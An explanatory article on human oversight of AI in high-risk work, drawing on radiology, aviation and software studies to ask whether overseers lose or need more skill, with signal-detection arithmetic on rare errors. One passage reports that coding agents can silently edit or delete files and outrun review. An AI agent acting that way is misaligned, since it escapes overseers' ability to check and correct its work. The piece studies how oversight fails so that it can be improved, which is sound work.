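# Does overseeing AI in high-risk work reduce or increase the skill the human overseer needs?

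## What does a human overseer of AI do, and what counts as skill in that work?

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person (the overseer) checks an AI system's outputs or operation and can correct the system, reject its outputs or stop it. Hospitals, airlines, public agencies and software firms rely on overseers, usually because the system does most of the work well and some of it badly, often with no outward sign of which. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines oversight as monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight does not arise incidentally. An organisation has to give someone the role and prepare them for it. The overseer is often also the system's user, as when a radiologist working with a diagnostic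 tool overrides one of its findings.

The overseer's skill matters most in high-risk domains, where an uncaught error can injure people or deprive them of a right or a livelihood. Health care and critical infrastructure are the usual examples. EDPS also lists decisions about social benefits, recruitment and credit, and the EU's AI Act applies a similar test based on whether a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The risk depends on how the software is used. The same language model can draft party invitations and X-ray reports, but only the reports need a doctor's oversight. A domain can be high-risk even if errors are rare, because one error in ten thousand may still kill someone.

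### Three oversight jobs

Some overseers approve each output before it takes effect. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed radiologists in a 12-hospital US health system where an AI model drafted a report on each X-ray, typically within three seconds. The radiologist compared the draft with the image, then edited and finalised the report before other clinicians acted on it. This took 160 seconds on average, compared with 189 without a draft. The radiologists made substantial edits, which came to 31 words for every 100 the model had written in the median chest report and 63 in the median report on other parts of the body, though these counts do not distinguish corrected diagnoses from changes in phrasing. Some hospitals add a second check. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation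 in clinical practice* describes a procedure in which senior physicians review and sign reports before the hospital releases them.

An airline pilot has a different job, which is to watch a running system and take over when it goes wrong. Autopilots are older than modern AI and most of what they do is not AI, but no other occupation has overseen capable machines for so long. On today's airliners, automation can control the aircraft from just after take-off until landing. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, cites an estimate by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator, that automation is in use for 90 percent of flight time. The pilots spend most of that time monitoring the flight path, the automation's current mode and the aircraft's systems, and cross-checking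 each other. The industry used to call the crew member with this duty the "pilot not flying", but in 2003 the FAA began to favour "pilot monitoring", reasoning that a job title should describe what people do.

Software developers increasingly do a third kind of oversight, the review of finished work. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, such as reading and changing files and running tests, before handing back the result. The developer then decides whether to keep the code, and reading it may not be enough to make that decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent can silently edit or delete files as it works, and that it produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Agents also stop to ask permission for particular actions, so the same developer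 may approve individual steps and later review the result.

Writers on the subject often sort these jobs by where the person stands in relation to the loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The broad term "human-in-the-loop oversight" covers all three. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this spatial picture hides more than it reveals, and they ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the radiologist does nothing, no report goes out, and they call this a gate. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft stays on the path the automation is holding, and the human is a switch.

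Some reviewers of finished work can still stop it from being used. A developer who must approve new code before it goes live can block it, however late the review comes, but one who finds a fault in last month's release can only change what happens next. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who were also in this second position. Each tutor read at least five logs a week of conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. By the time a tutor found a bad explanation, the student had already read it. The researchers expect this kind of delayed review to spread because it scales better than watching in real time.

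This difference affects the skill the overseer needs. An overseer at a gate faces a decision every time, and the danger is that she makes it carelessly, while a pilot has to notice that there is a decision to make and then make it in the time left. Sometimes there is no time, and no amount of skill would help. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for any driver to correct, and conclude that the driver is not meaningfully overseeing the braking at that moment.

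### Four senses of "skill"

People who argue about whether oversight takes more or less skill often have different quantities in mind. At least four need separate names.

- **Required skill** is what it takes to do the oversight job well, whoever holds the post.
- **Held skill** is what a particular overseer has at a given time.
- **Used skill** is what an ordinary day of oversight calls on.
- **Recognised skill** is what employers pay for or the law demands.

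A pilot's required, used and held skill can differ widely. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines on keeping an aircraft on a safe path, the required skill is very high, because a pilot must be able to fly by hand at any time, for an entire flight if need be, without help from automated systems. The used skill is much lower because, according to the same guidance, pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of the flight, usually take-off and landing. The FAA lists a decline in held skill at manual flying as a potential vulnerability and asks airlines to give pilots opportunities to practise.

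The skills that aviation rules test have not always matched the skills that pilots need. US rules list manoeuvres that pilots must fly by hand in training, including recovery from a stall and a take-off with a simulated engine failure. But the FAA concedes that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill outside those exercises. A pilot could therefore satisfy the rule and still have lost some of the skill it was meant to protect. The DOT Office of Inspector General found in 2016 that regulators and industry agreed that monitoring was important to safety, yet the FAA's new training rule did not require airlines to evaluate how well pilots do it.

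So better autopilots can reduce the used skill, leave the required skill unchanged (or add monitoring to it), erode the held skill, and leave the recognised skill unchanged until someone rewrites a regulation. "Automation has deskilled pilots" and "flying a modern airliner takes more skill than it used to" can both be true, if the first refers to held skill and the second to required skill.

### Doing the task and checking it

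Task skill is the ability to do the work without the AI, such as reading an X-ray, flying an approach or writing a function. Checking skill is the ability to tell whether an AI output is right or wrong and act accordingly.

The skill of checking a task plainly overlaps with the skill of doing it. Mitchell and colleagues hold that someone who approves an agent's actions has to assess each decision "as a task expert" and also keep track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. On that account, checking requires task skill and more. The overlap need not be complete, though. A radiologist may read images superbly and not know which kinds of image the software tends to get wrong. A checker also sometimes has help that the doer lacked. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with a background in psychology or computer science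 to oversee an AI that graded student tests. The participants got 82 graded answers, 20 minutes and a sample solution. The solution made part of the work a matter of comparison, which is easier than solving the exercise. But anyone who tried to check every answer had less than 15 seconds for each.

Checking skill is hard to measure because good results may come from the AI rather than the person overseeing it. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, where they design a test of how well people work with AI. Someone who submits the AI's answer without checking it can earn the same mark as an expert user, in which case the mark measures the AI. Similarly, if nearly all of a hospital's radiology reports are correct, the radiologists may be excellent overseers, or the software may be good and the radiologists inattentive.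 Peh and colleagues therefore test a person's own understanding with the AI switched off, and treat checking as something to score separately.

When doing a task and overseeing an AI that does it require different skills, it is not obvious who should be the overseer. Most overseers are domain experts, who can do the task themselves. But Faas and colleagues also describe "oversight experts", who are trained to detect AI failures and not to do the task. Large organisations may want both. In Gaube and colleagues' example of a hospital, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the AI's performance. The safety officer might notice that the system has flagged fewer bleeds since the spring, even if they couldn't find a bleed on a scan themselves. It is harder to say whether someone with only that sort of training could also judge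 individual outputs.

An overseer needs the power to act as well as skill. In 2020 the exams regulator in England, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to EDPS the group had no power to alter the algorithm. More expertise would not have given the group that power. Before blaming failed oversight on a lack of skill, it is worth checking whether the overseer could have acted.

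### Misses, false alarms and automation bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe the checking of AI in terms borrowed from psychologists' long-running research on how people detect a faint signal against a noisy background. An overseer can go wrong by letting an error through (a miss) or by flagging a correct output as wrong (a false alarm). In a hospital, a miss might mean that a patient with a collapsed lung is sent home, while a false alarm might waste a few minutes or lead to an unnecessary scan.

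How often an overseer accepts wrong outputs or rejects right ones depends partly on sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well the person can tell the two apart. It also depends on how readily the person flags outputs, which the technical literature calls the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study that used language models as overseers, defines the criterion as how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting an output.

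An invented case shows why sensitivity needs to be separated from readiness to flag. Two radiologists each check the same 100 drafts, 10 of which contain an error. One catches 9 of the errors but also flags 30 of the good drafts. The other catches only 5 errors and flags 4 good drafts. If errors are deadly, the first may well be the one to hire. Yet their sensitivity is almost the same, with a d′ of about 1.7 for both, and she catches more errors because she flags more readily. If her colleague became more suspicious, he could probably match her figures without learning anything about X-rays. The share of errors caught is therefore not enough to measure checking skill, since an overseer with no skill could catch every error by rejecting every draft.

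Medical papers use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the share of real cases that a test catches. Huang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 72.7 percent for their AI's collapsed-lung alert, which flagged 24 of the 33 cases it should have. That percentage can rise just because a system flags more often. A higher d′ requires a better ability to distinguish real cases from the rest.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, or to overlook what the machine did not flag. An overseer who trusts the system may demand overwhelming proof before contradicting it, or may stop looking closely and so have less evidence to judge by. From 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, but officers still made the decision on custody or rehabilitation. They frequently followed the tool's recommendation,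 which EDPS presents as a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but frequent agreement is not enough to show bias, because people who follow good advice also agree with it most of the time. To tell the difference, one has to know what the officers did when the tool was wrong.

### The dispute

Some argue that overseeing a machine makes people worse at overseeing it, because they spend long stretches watching a machine that rarely needs intervention and lose the skills they would need in an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending to AI agents a warning that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave about industrial automation in 1983. Others argue that oversight takes more skill than the old job did, because the machine handles the routine cases and the person must catch its rare and serious errors. Still others disagree, arguing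 that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a less skilled person can oversee work that once took an expert.

Only the last two of these views contradict each other, since both are about the skill the job requires. The argument that long hours of passive watching erode skill is about the skill the overseer has, so it is compatible with either. If that argument is right and the job also now demands more skill, overseers are losing ability while needing more of it.

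## Why would oversight take skill away, and why would it demand more?

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued both that oversight erodes operators' skill and that it demands more skill from them. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical production, where a computer ran the plant and an operator stood by in case something went wrong. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, places her paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operator error had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators responded by calling to remove operators from such systems altogether.

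Bainbridge thought that trying to eliminate the operator would backfire. Designers make mistakes too, and they still leave the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and, if it fails, either take over or call someone who can.

### How an overseer loses skill

Experienced operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, with few adjustments, and the plant settles smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argues that skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so someone who has spent years watching a computer do the job may handle the plant like a beginner. Faults also become harder to diagnose, because when the output starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their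 own last correction was clumsy.

The studies she cites for this compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones. That comparison shows what skill an operator could lose, but not how fast any one person loses it.

Knowledge also fades when people don't use it. People recall faster what they recall often, and Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that her readers once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. An operator who meets an unfamiliar fault has to understand the process well enough to devise a new plan. She argues that people develop this understanding only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, and asks when that lawyer would lose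 the ability to sense a strategic omission.

The lawyer in this example has at least drafted contracts before. Many of the operators Bainbridge wrote about also had experience doing the work themselves, as manual controllers. She feared they were "riding on their skills" in a way that later generations could not. Deskilling is the decline of a skill people already have because a machine has taken over the work. Later generations would suffer from never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because the machine did the work from the start of their training. If she is right, oversight looks misleadingly good in the first years of automation, because the overseers still have skills that the new job would never have taught them.

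Bainbridge also points out that people who control a plant by hand carry in their heads a picture of its current state and what they expect it to do next. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An overseer who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. This problem is distinct from lost skill, though it is often classed as such, because even the best operator would face it the day after a refresher course.

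Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. Not knowing what the system was doing would explain this result at least as well as fading skill would. According to slides from a NASA lecture, the more of the work a system does, the more it helps when it is right and the greater the problems when it fails. The lecture links people's poor response to these failures with a loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on.

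Handing control to automation doesn't always leave a person less able to cope, and it can sometimes help. Bainbridge reports a study in which pilots said that, with the autopilot on, they planned less deeply when the trouble was in the environment around the aircraft, but more deeply when the emergency was in the aircraft itself. The suggested reason for the deeper planning was that the autopilot had freed them to think.

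### Why taking over would demand more

When an operator has to take over control of a plant, something has probably already gone wrong, and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concludes that the operator "needs to be more rather than less skilled" than average, and less loaded with other work. Operators need skill even when they have written procedures, because the procedures can't cover every possibility and operators have to fill the gaps. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

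Automating part of a job can also make the remaining work harder. Someone who controls a plant all day gets constant practice at small problems, which helps with the large ones. If automation handles the small problems, the operator faces the large ones without that practice. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training. An employer who looks only at ordinary days would probably conclude that they need the least.

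Calling a more experienced colleague doesn't solve the problem either. An operator who only had to raise the alarm might need little skill, but the supervisor who answered the call would also need to have practised.

The argument that machines take the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people fits pilots, who have to take over a moving aircraft in a state the automation could not handle. It fits radiologists who oversee AI less well, because it assumes that machines fail where people would find the work hard, and AI systems sometimes fail at work people find easy. For example, a drafted X-ray report might put a fracture in the left wrist when the image shows it in the right. That would be a serious error, but a medical student could catch it. If most of an AI's errors were like that, the overseer would need patience and a habit of checking, but not necessarily more expertise than radiologists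 had twenty years ago. Oversight demands more skill than the old job only if a good share of the errors are subtle or hard to correct.

### The impossible task

Bainbridge's more radical objection to monitoring is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The computer may weigh more variables than a person can, and do it faster, so nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge asks on what basis a human can accept or reject these decisions if human judgement was not good enough to make them.

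Figures in the World Economic Forum article illustrate her point. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, experts with PhDs answer about 65 percent correctly, while the leading AI model in 2026 scores about 94 percent. If an expert overseeing that model answered every question independently and overruled the model whenever they disagreed, the final answers would all be the expert's, and the score would drop from about 94 percent to about 65. To improve on the model, the expert would have to find the roughly 6 wrong answers in every 100 without rejecting too many of the right ones, which takes more than being good at the questions.

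This claim differs from "the job needs more skill", because if the task is truly impossible, neither training nor hiring better people will help. It also rests on the assumption that checking a decision means making it again. That may be true of the decisions Bainbridge had in mind, which are made in seconds. But a person with an afternoon and some independent evidence can often find out that an answer is wrong without being able to produce the right one.

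### Watching, tiring and trusting

The argument about lost skill usually comes with a claim about attention, for which the evidence is older and much more plentiful. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more of the submarines' radar blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

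Mackworth built a simulated display, the Clock Test, on which observers watched a hand move in regular steps and reported when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time on watch the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, adds that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

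The observers' performance fell within thirty minutes and recovered after a phone call, too quickly for them to have forgotten and relearned how to recognise a jumping clock hand. They still had the skill but applied it less well. Much of the research since then has asked whether tired observers become less able to tell signals from non-signals (a fall in sensitivity, or d′) or just more reluctant to report what they see. Two papers published in 1963 came to opposite conclusions, and the dispute is still not fully settled. The 2025 review finds that reluctance often increases over a watch. According to the review, some apparent losses of sensitivity are artefacts, which arise when observers raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall any further, but it does not dismiss all such losses.

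Drawing on Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that it is "humanly impossible" to keep watch for unlikely abnormalities, so an alarm must do it. She also asked who would notice if the alarm broke. "Humanly impossible" overstates what the experiments found. In three sets of laboratory results reproduced in the review, observers were still catching between half and three-quarters of the signals at the end of watches lasting 80 minutes or more. That would be far too low a rate for someone monitoring a reactor. Those observers also had about 30 signals an hour to find, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.

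*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) bases the conclusion in its title on a review of behavioural, neural and self-reported evidence. For a long time researchers had instead attributed the decrement to boredom, thinking that watching is undemanding and the mind drifts without stimulation. The review found that people who keep watch become less engaged and more distressed, and that harder watching tasks make both worse. An overseer can therefore end a shift exhausted having used very little of what they know, so we can't infer how much skill the job uses from how tiring it is, or the reverse.

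The decrement is less certain in experts doing real work than the volume of laboratory research suggests. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of it in real working conditions, with mixed results. They studied 360 specialists in England who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Targets were rare, with screening detecting cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 of the women, yet the share of cancers the readers found did not change over 200 women's mammograms, which took most readers more than two hours without a proper break. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. They also raised fewer false alarms, and the proportion of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent. Their d′ stayed about the same, and the researchers think the readers became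 less willing to call something a cancer.

Although these specialists were not checking an AI, their job was much more like approving AI drafts than the job of Mackworth's observers was. They set their own pace, rested when they liked and had to make a decision about every image, whereas Mackworth's observers had to notice a brief event that could pass without any decision. Evidence from the clock therefore applies more to pilots, and to anyone watching a running agent, than to a radiologist who must sign each report.

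The radiologist has a different attention problem, complacency, which means checking a machine less after it has been reliable. Bainbridge expected it in operators whose automatic system had worked acceptably for a long time. She thought requiring them to write down the readings would not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Giving a bored overseer more to do may therefore relieve the boredom but cause complacency.

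Complacency does not reduce skill at first either. A busy doctor who only glances at a draft because the last hundred were good may still be able to find an error in it. But if she keeps doing this for years, she also stops practising, and Bainbridge's argument about unused knowledge begins to apply.

### When checking is easier than doing

The opposing view starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), the mathematical consultant John D. Cook gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable wherever checking its solution is far easier than generating one.

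In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, makes the broadest case, arguing that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and companies judge their employees' work in a small fraction of the time it takes to do it. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when the conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time.

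The NeurIPS figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conference rejects most submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree 62.5 percent of the time. A more important problem for conclusions about skill is that the reviewers are mostly researchers who write such papers themselves. They need less time than the writers did, but it doesn't follow that they need less expertise, and much of the talk about easy checking confuses the two. The football fan is a better example because the fan can't play, although the fan has a scoreboard to judge by.

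Most of the convincing cases involve some sort of test of the AI's output. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists running code, verifying mathematical proofs with a program such as Lean, and clicking web links. Each test replaces only part of the overseer's skill. If a link opens, it was not invented, but the reader still has to decide whether the page supports the claim. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone has to know enough mathematics to see whether the formal statement is the theorem they wanted.

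People can also prepare a way to check the work in advance. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases save a programmer from reading the code line by line. This is probably the best argument that overseers can be less skilled, since one expert can write a test that thousands of other people then use. Most of the expertise goes into writing the test, and the person running it may need very little, so long as it covers the errors that matter.

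Wei doesn't think checking is always easier than doing the work. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Leike also gives exceptions. If a reviewer suspects that code contains a hidden attack, running it to see what happens isn't safe, and rewriting the code from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw.

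People overseeing AI in high-risk work often get no feedback on whether its output was right, or get it too late. If an AI drafts an X-ray report that lists one fracture, the radiologist can check that fracture by looking at the place the report names, which is quicker than searching the whole image. But the report also implies that there is nothing else to find, and the only way to check that is to search the whole image, which is the original task. An overseer usually has to establish that there are no errors, which is much harder than confirming one that someone has pointed out.

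### When a fallback skill stops mattering

Another argument on the same side accepts that people will lose skills but denies that the loss will matter for long. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System, made this argument at a conference, as Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* Chehade used to worry that younger surgeons trained in laparoscopic and robotic surgery, which work through small incisions, would not know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because the technology can now handle many of those complications.

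Chehade's example suggests that losing a skill does not always reduce safety. Surgeons became less skilled at open surgery, but the need for it also fell, and a hospital that insisted on keeping every old technique alive might have used its surgeons' time badly. However, the example is one surgeon's recollection, without complication rates, and it covers "many" complications, not all. Patients with the others still need a surgeon who can operate the old way, as did patients during the intervening fifteen years. Keyhole surgeons also still operate, and they have gained new manual skills in place of the old ones, whereas an overseer who stops reading X-rays because an AI reads them may gain no skill in exchange.

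Bainbridge accepted that the fallback skill is sometimes unnecessary. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, she wrote, it should shut down automatically, and nobody needs to be able to run it by hand. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so someone or something must keep it stable. Some failures, such as those in certain nuclear reactors, happen too fast for any operator to respond, and she thought such reactors should not be built without a reliable automatic response.

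A safe way to stop an automatic system is of limited use unless someone knows when to use it. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. When an AI drafts a fluent but wrong report, the failure isn't obvious. The hospital could easily withhold the report and accept some delay, but the radiologist has to spot the error first.

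### Which of the arguments can be true together

Overseers can lose skill while their job demands more of it. The loss is harmful only if the job still requires the skill they lose. If Chehade is right about open surgery, surgeons have lost a real skill and most patients are no worse off. Similarly, if checking an AI's work takes little task skill, overseers could lose much of theirs without harm.

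Checking takes less skill than doing the task in some jobs but not in others. This depends on whether the overseer can recognise errors without being able to do the task, and on whether the system can fail safely once an error is recognised. A developer testing a new page layout on a private copy of a website may have both advantages, because the errors show on the screen and the old version is still running. Someone who could not have written the code might oversee that work fairly well. A radiologist can stop a bad report but may need all of a radiologist's training to know that it is bad. An alarm may make a failure obvious to everyone on an aircraft's flight deck, but someone still has to fly the aircraft.

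The World Economic Forum article proposes one test for every overseer, whether they could still do the job without the AI. The test makes sense for the pilot, who may have to fly without the AI. But it could disqualify a developer who is a good overseer, and a radiologist could pass it and still sign an incorrect report after a glance.

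## How does the rarity of errors change what the overseer must be able to do?

Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems would need the greatest investment in operator training. We can check a version of this idea with arithmetic from signal detection theory, where d′ comes from. When an AI improves from one wrong output in ten to one in a thousand, an output that looks doubtful is much more likely to be correct than before. An overseer whose skill hasn't changed then has good reason to flag fewer outputs, and so will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

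### Where to draw the line

Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the amount varies, so some correct X-ray reports look more suspicious than some wrong ones. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) uses the equal-variance version of the model, in which the evidence from correct outputs follows one bell curve and the evidence from wrong outputs follows another of the same width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The overseer flags an output when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion, c, which is measured from the midpoint between the peaks.

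The best criterion depends on the AI's error rate, p, and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Evidence at a level x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. Flagging is worthwhile when that ratio is larger than

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and the ratio reaches β when x equals

c = ln(β) / d′

The first part of β is the odds that an output is correct before anyone looks at it. The second part lowers the criterion when misses are worse than false alarms. An overseer with criterion c catches a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of the errors and wrongly flags a share Φ(−d′/2 − c) of the correct outputs. Here Φ(z) is the fraction of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z.

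*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates how the consequences of errors should affect a decision, using a commuter who chooses each day whether to cycle or drive. A commuter who hates getting soaked should drive at the first grey cloud, even though it often won't rain. Maniscalco and colleagues make the same point formally. A decision criterion is optimal only for a particular goal, and the one that produces the fewest mistakes may not minimize the harm they cause.

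### From one error in ten to one in a thousand

An overseer with a d′ of 2 could judge 84 percent of outputs correctly if half of them were wrong and missing an error were as serious as flagging a correct output.

Suppose the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and missing an error is still as bad as raising a false alarm. The odds are 9 to 1 that a given output is correct, so the best criterion is ln(9)/2, or about 1.1, and the overseer catches 46 percent of the errors. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the odds are 999 to 1 and the best criterion rises to about 3.5. The same overseer, still making the best possible decisions, catches 0.7 percent of the errors.

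| Situation | Errors in 10,000 outputs | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% error rate, d′ = 2, equal costs | 1,000 | 461 | 161 |
| 0.1% error rate, d′ = 2, equal costs | 10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% error rate, d′ = 2, a miss 111 times as costly as a false alarm | 10 | 4.6 | 179 |
| 0.1% error rate, d′ = 3.6, equal costs | 10 | 4.6 | 1 |

If the costs really are equal, approving almost everything is the right policy, even though the overseer then catches under 1 percent of errors. The public is also safer than before, since about 10 errors get through instead of 539, but the overseer contributes almost nothing to that safety.

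The improvement also depends on the number of outputs staying the same. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors cause large losses, gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people write them. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

An organisation that wants to keep catching 46 percent of the errors has two options. It can use a much more skilled overseer, whose d′ would have to be about 3.6 instead of 2. When half the outputs contain errors, that means judging 96 percent of outputs correctly instead of 84. Or it can have the overseer treat a miss as 111 times as bad as a false alarm, which brings β back to 9 and the criterion back to 1.1. This takes no extra skill, but the overseer has to keep raising about 39 false alarms for every error caught.

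A ratio of 111 is not absurd in high-risk work, where a miss can kill someone. But it only matters if the overseer acts on it. A reviewer whose manager complains about each delay, and who never hears about the misses, has an incentive to put avoiding delays ahead of catching errors. So if overseers catch a smaller share of errors after a system improves, their employer can't conclude from this that they have lost skill or need training. Rarer errors require more skill only if the organisation wants to keep its catch rate and won't accept the false alarms that come with it.

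A d′ of 2 may also be higher than real overseers achieve. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and flagged 10 percent of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55 percent of the ratings that were four points off, but 29 percent of those that were two points off. If the error rate is 0.1 percent and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best strategy for an overseer with a d′ of 1.1 is, in practice, never to flag anything.

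### What people do when targets are rare

The model describes what an overseer should do, but people also tend to flag less when targets are rare, and so miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes laboratory experiments in which untrained people searched cluttered, X-ray-like images for tools. They missed a larger share of the tools when 2 percent of images contained one than when 50 percent did, and they raised fewer false alarms. Each image stayed on the screen until the person decided, so this effect is different from the vigilance decrement that Mackworth found with brief signals. Wolfe reports the same pattern in cytologists reading cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners.

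*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the most realistic test, which took place in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists. Half of the added cases showed cancer, but they arrived so slowly that cancers rose only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent of the workload. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, compared with 30 percent missed in the clinic. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

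The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But people who know they are being scored may look harder, and a quiet laboratory session differs from an ordinary working day. The researchers could not remove this problem, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

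In the equal-variance model, these results imply that the criterion rose only slightly, from about −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic. If a missed cancer and a false alarm were equally bad, the best criterion at a cancer rate of 1 percent would have been about 3.4, and the radiologists would have found hardly any cancers. By the formula, they treated a missed cancer as about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. So these radiologists were already making much of the adjustment that rarity calls for, and they still missed nearly a third of the cancers.

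Their d′ also seems to have fallen, from about 1.8 to 1.4. This is less certain, because false alarms fell only from 27 to 20 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. If the fall is real, the radiologists may have searched less thoroughly as well as demanded more evidence. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe a model by Wolfe and Van Wert in which people looking for rare targets both demand more evidence and give up sooner. Wolfe's summary is that the change in criterion is important but only part of the explanation. An instruction to flag more readily would help with the criterion, but someone who stops looking too soon needs more time on each image.

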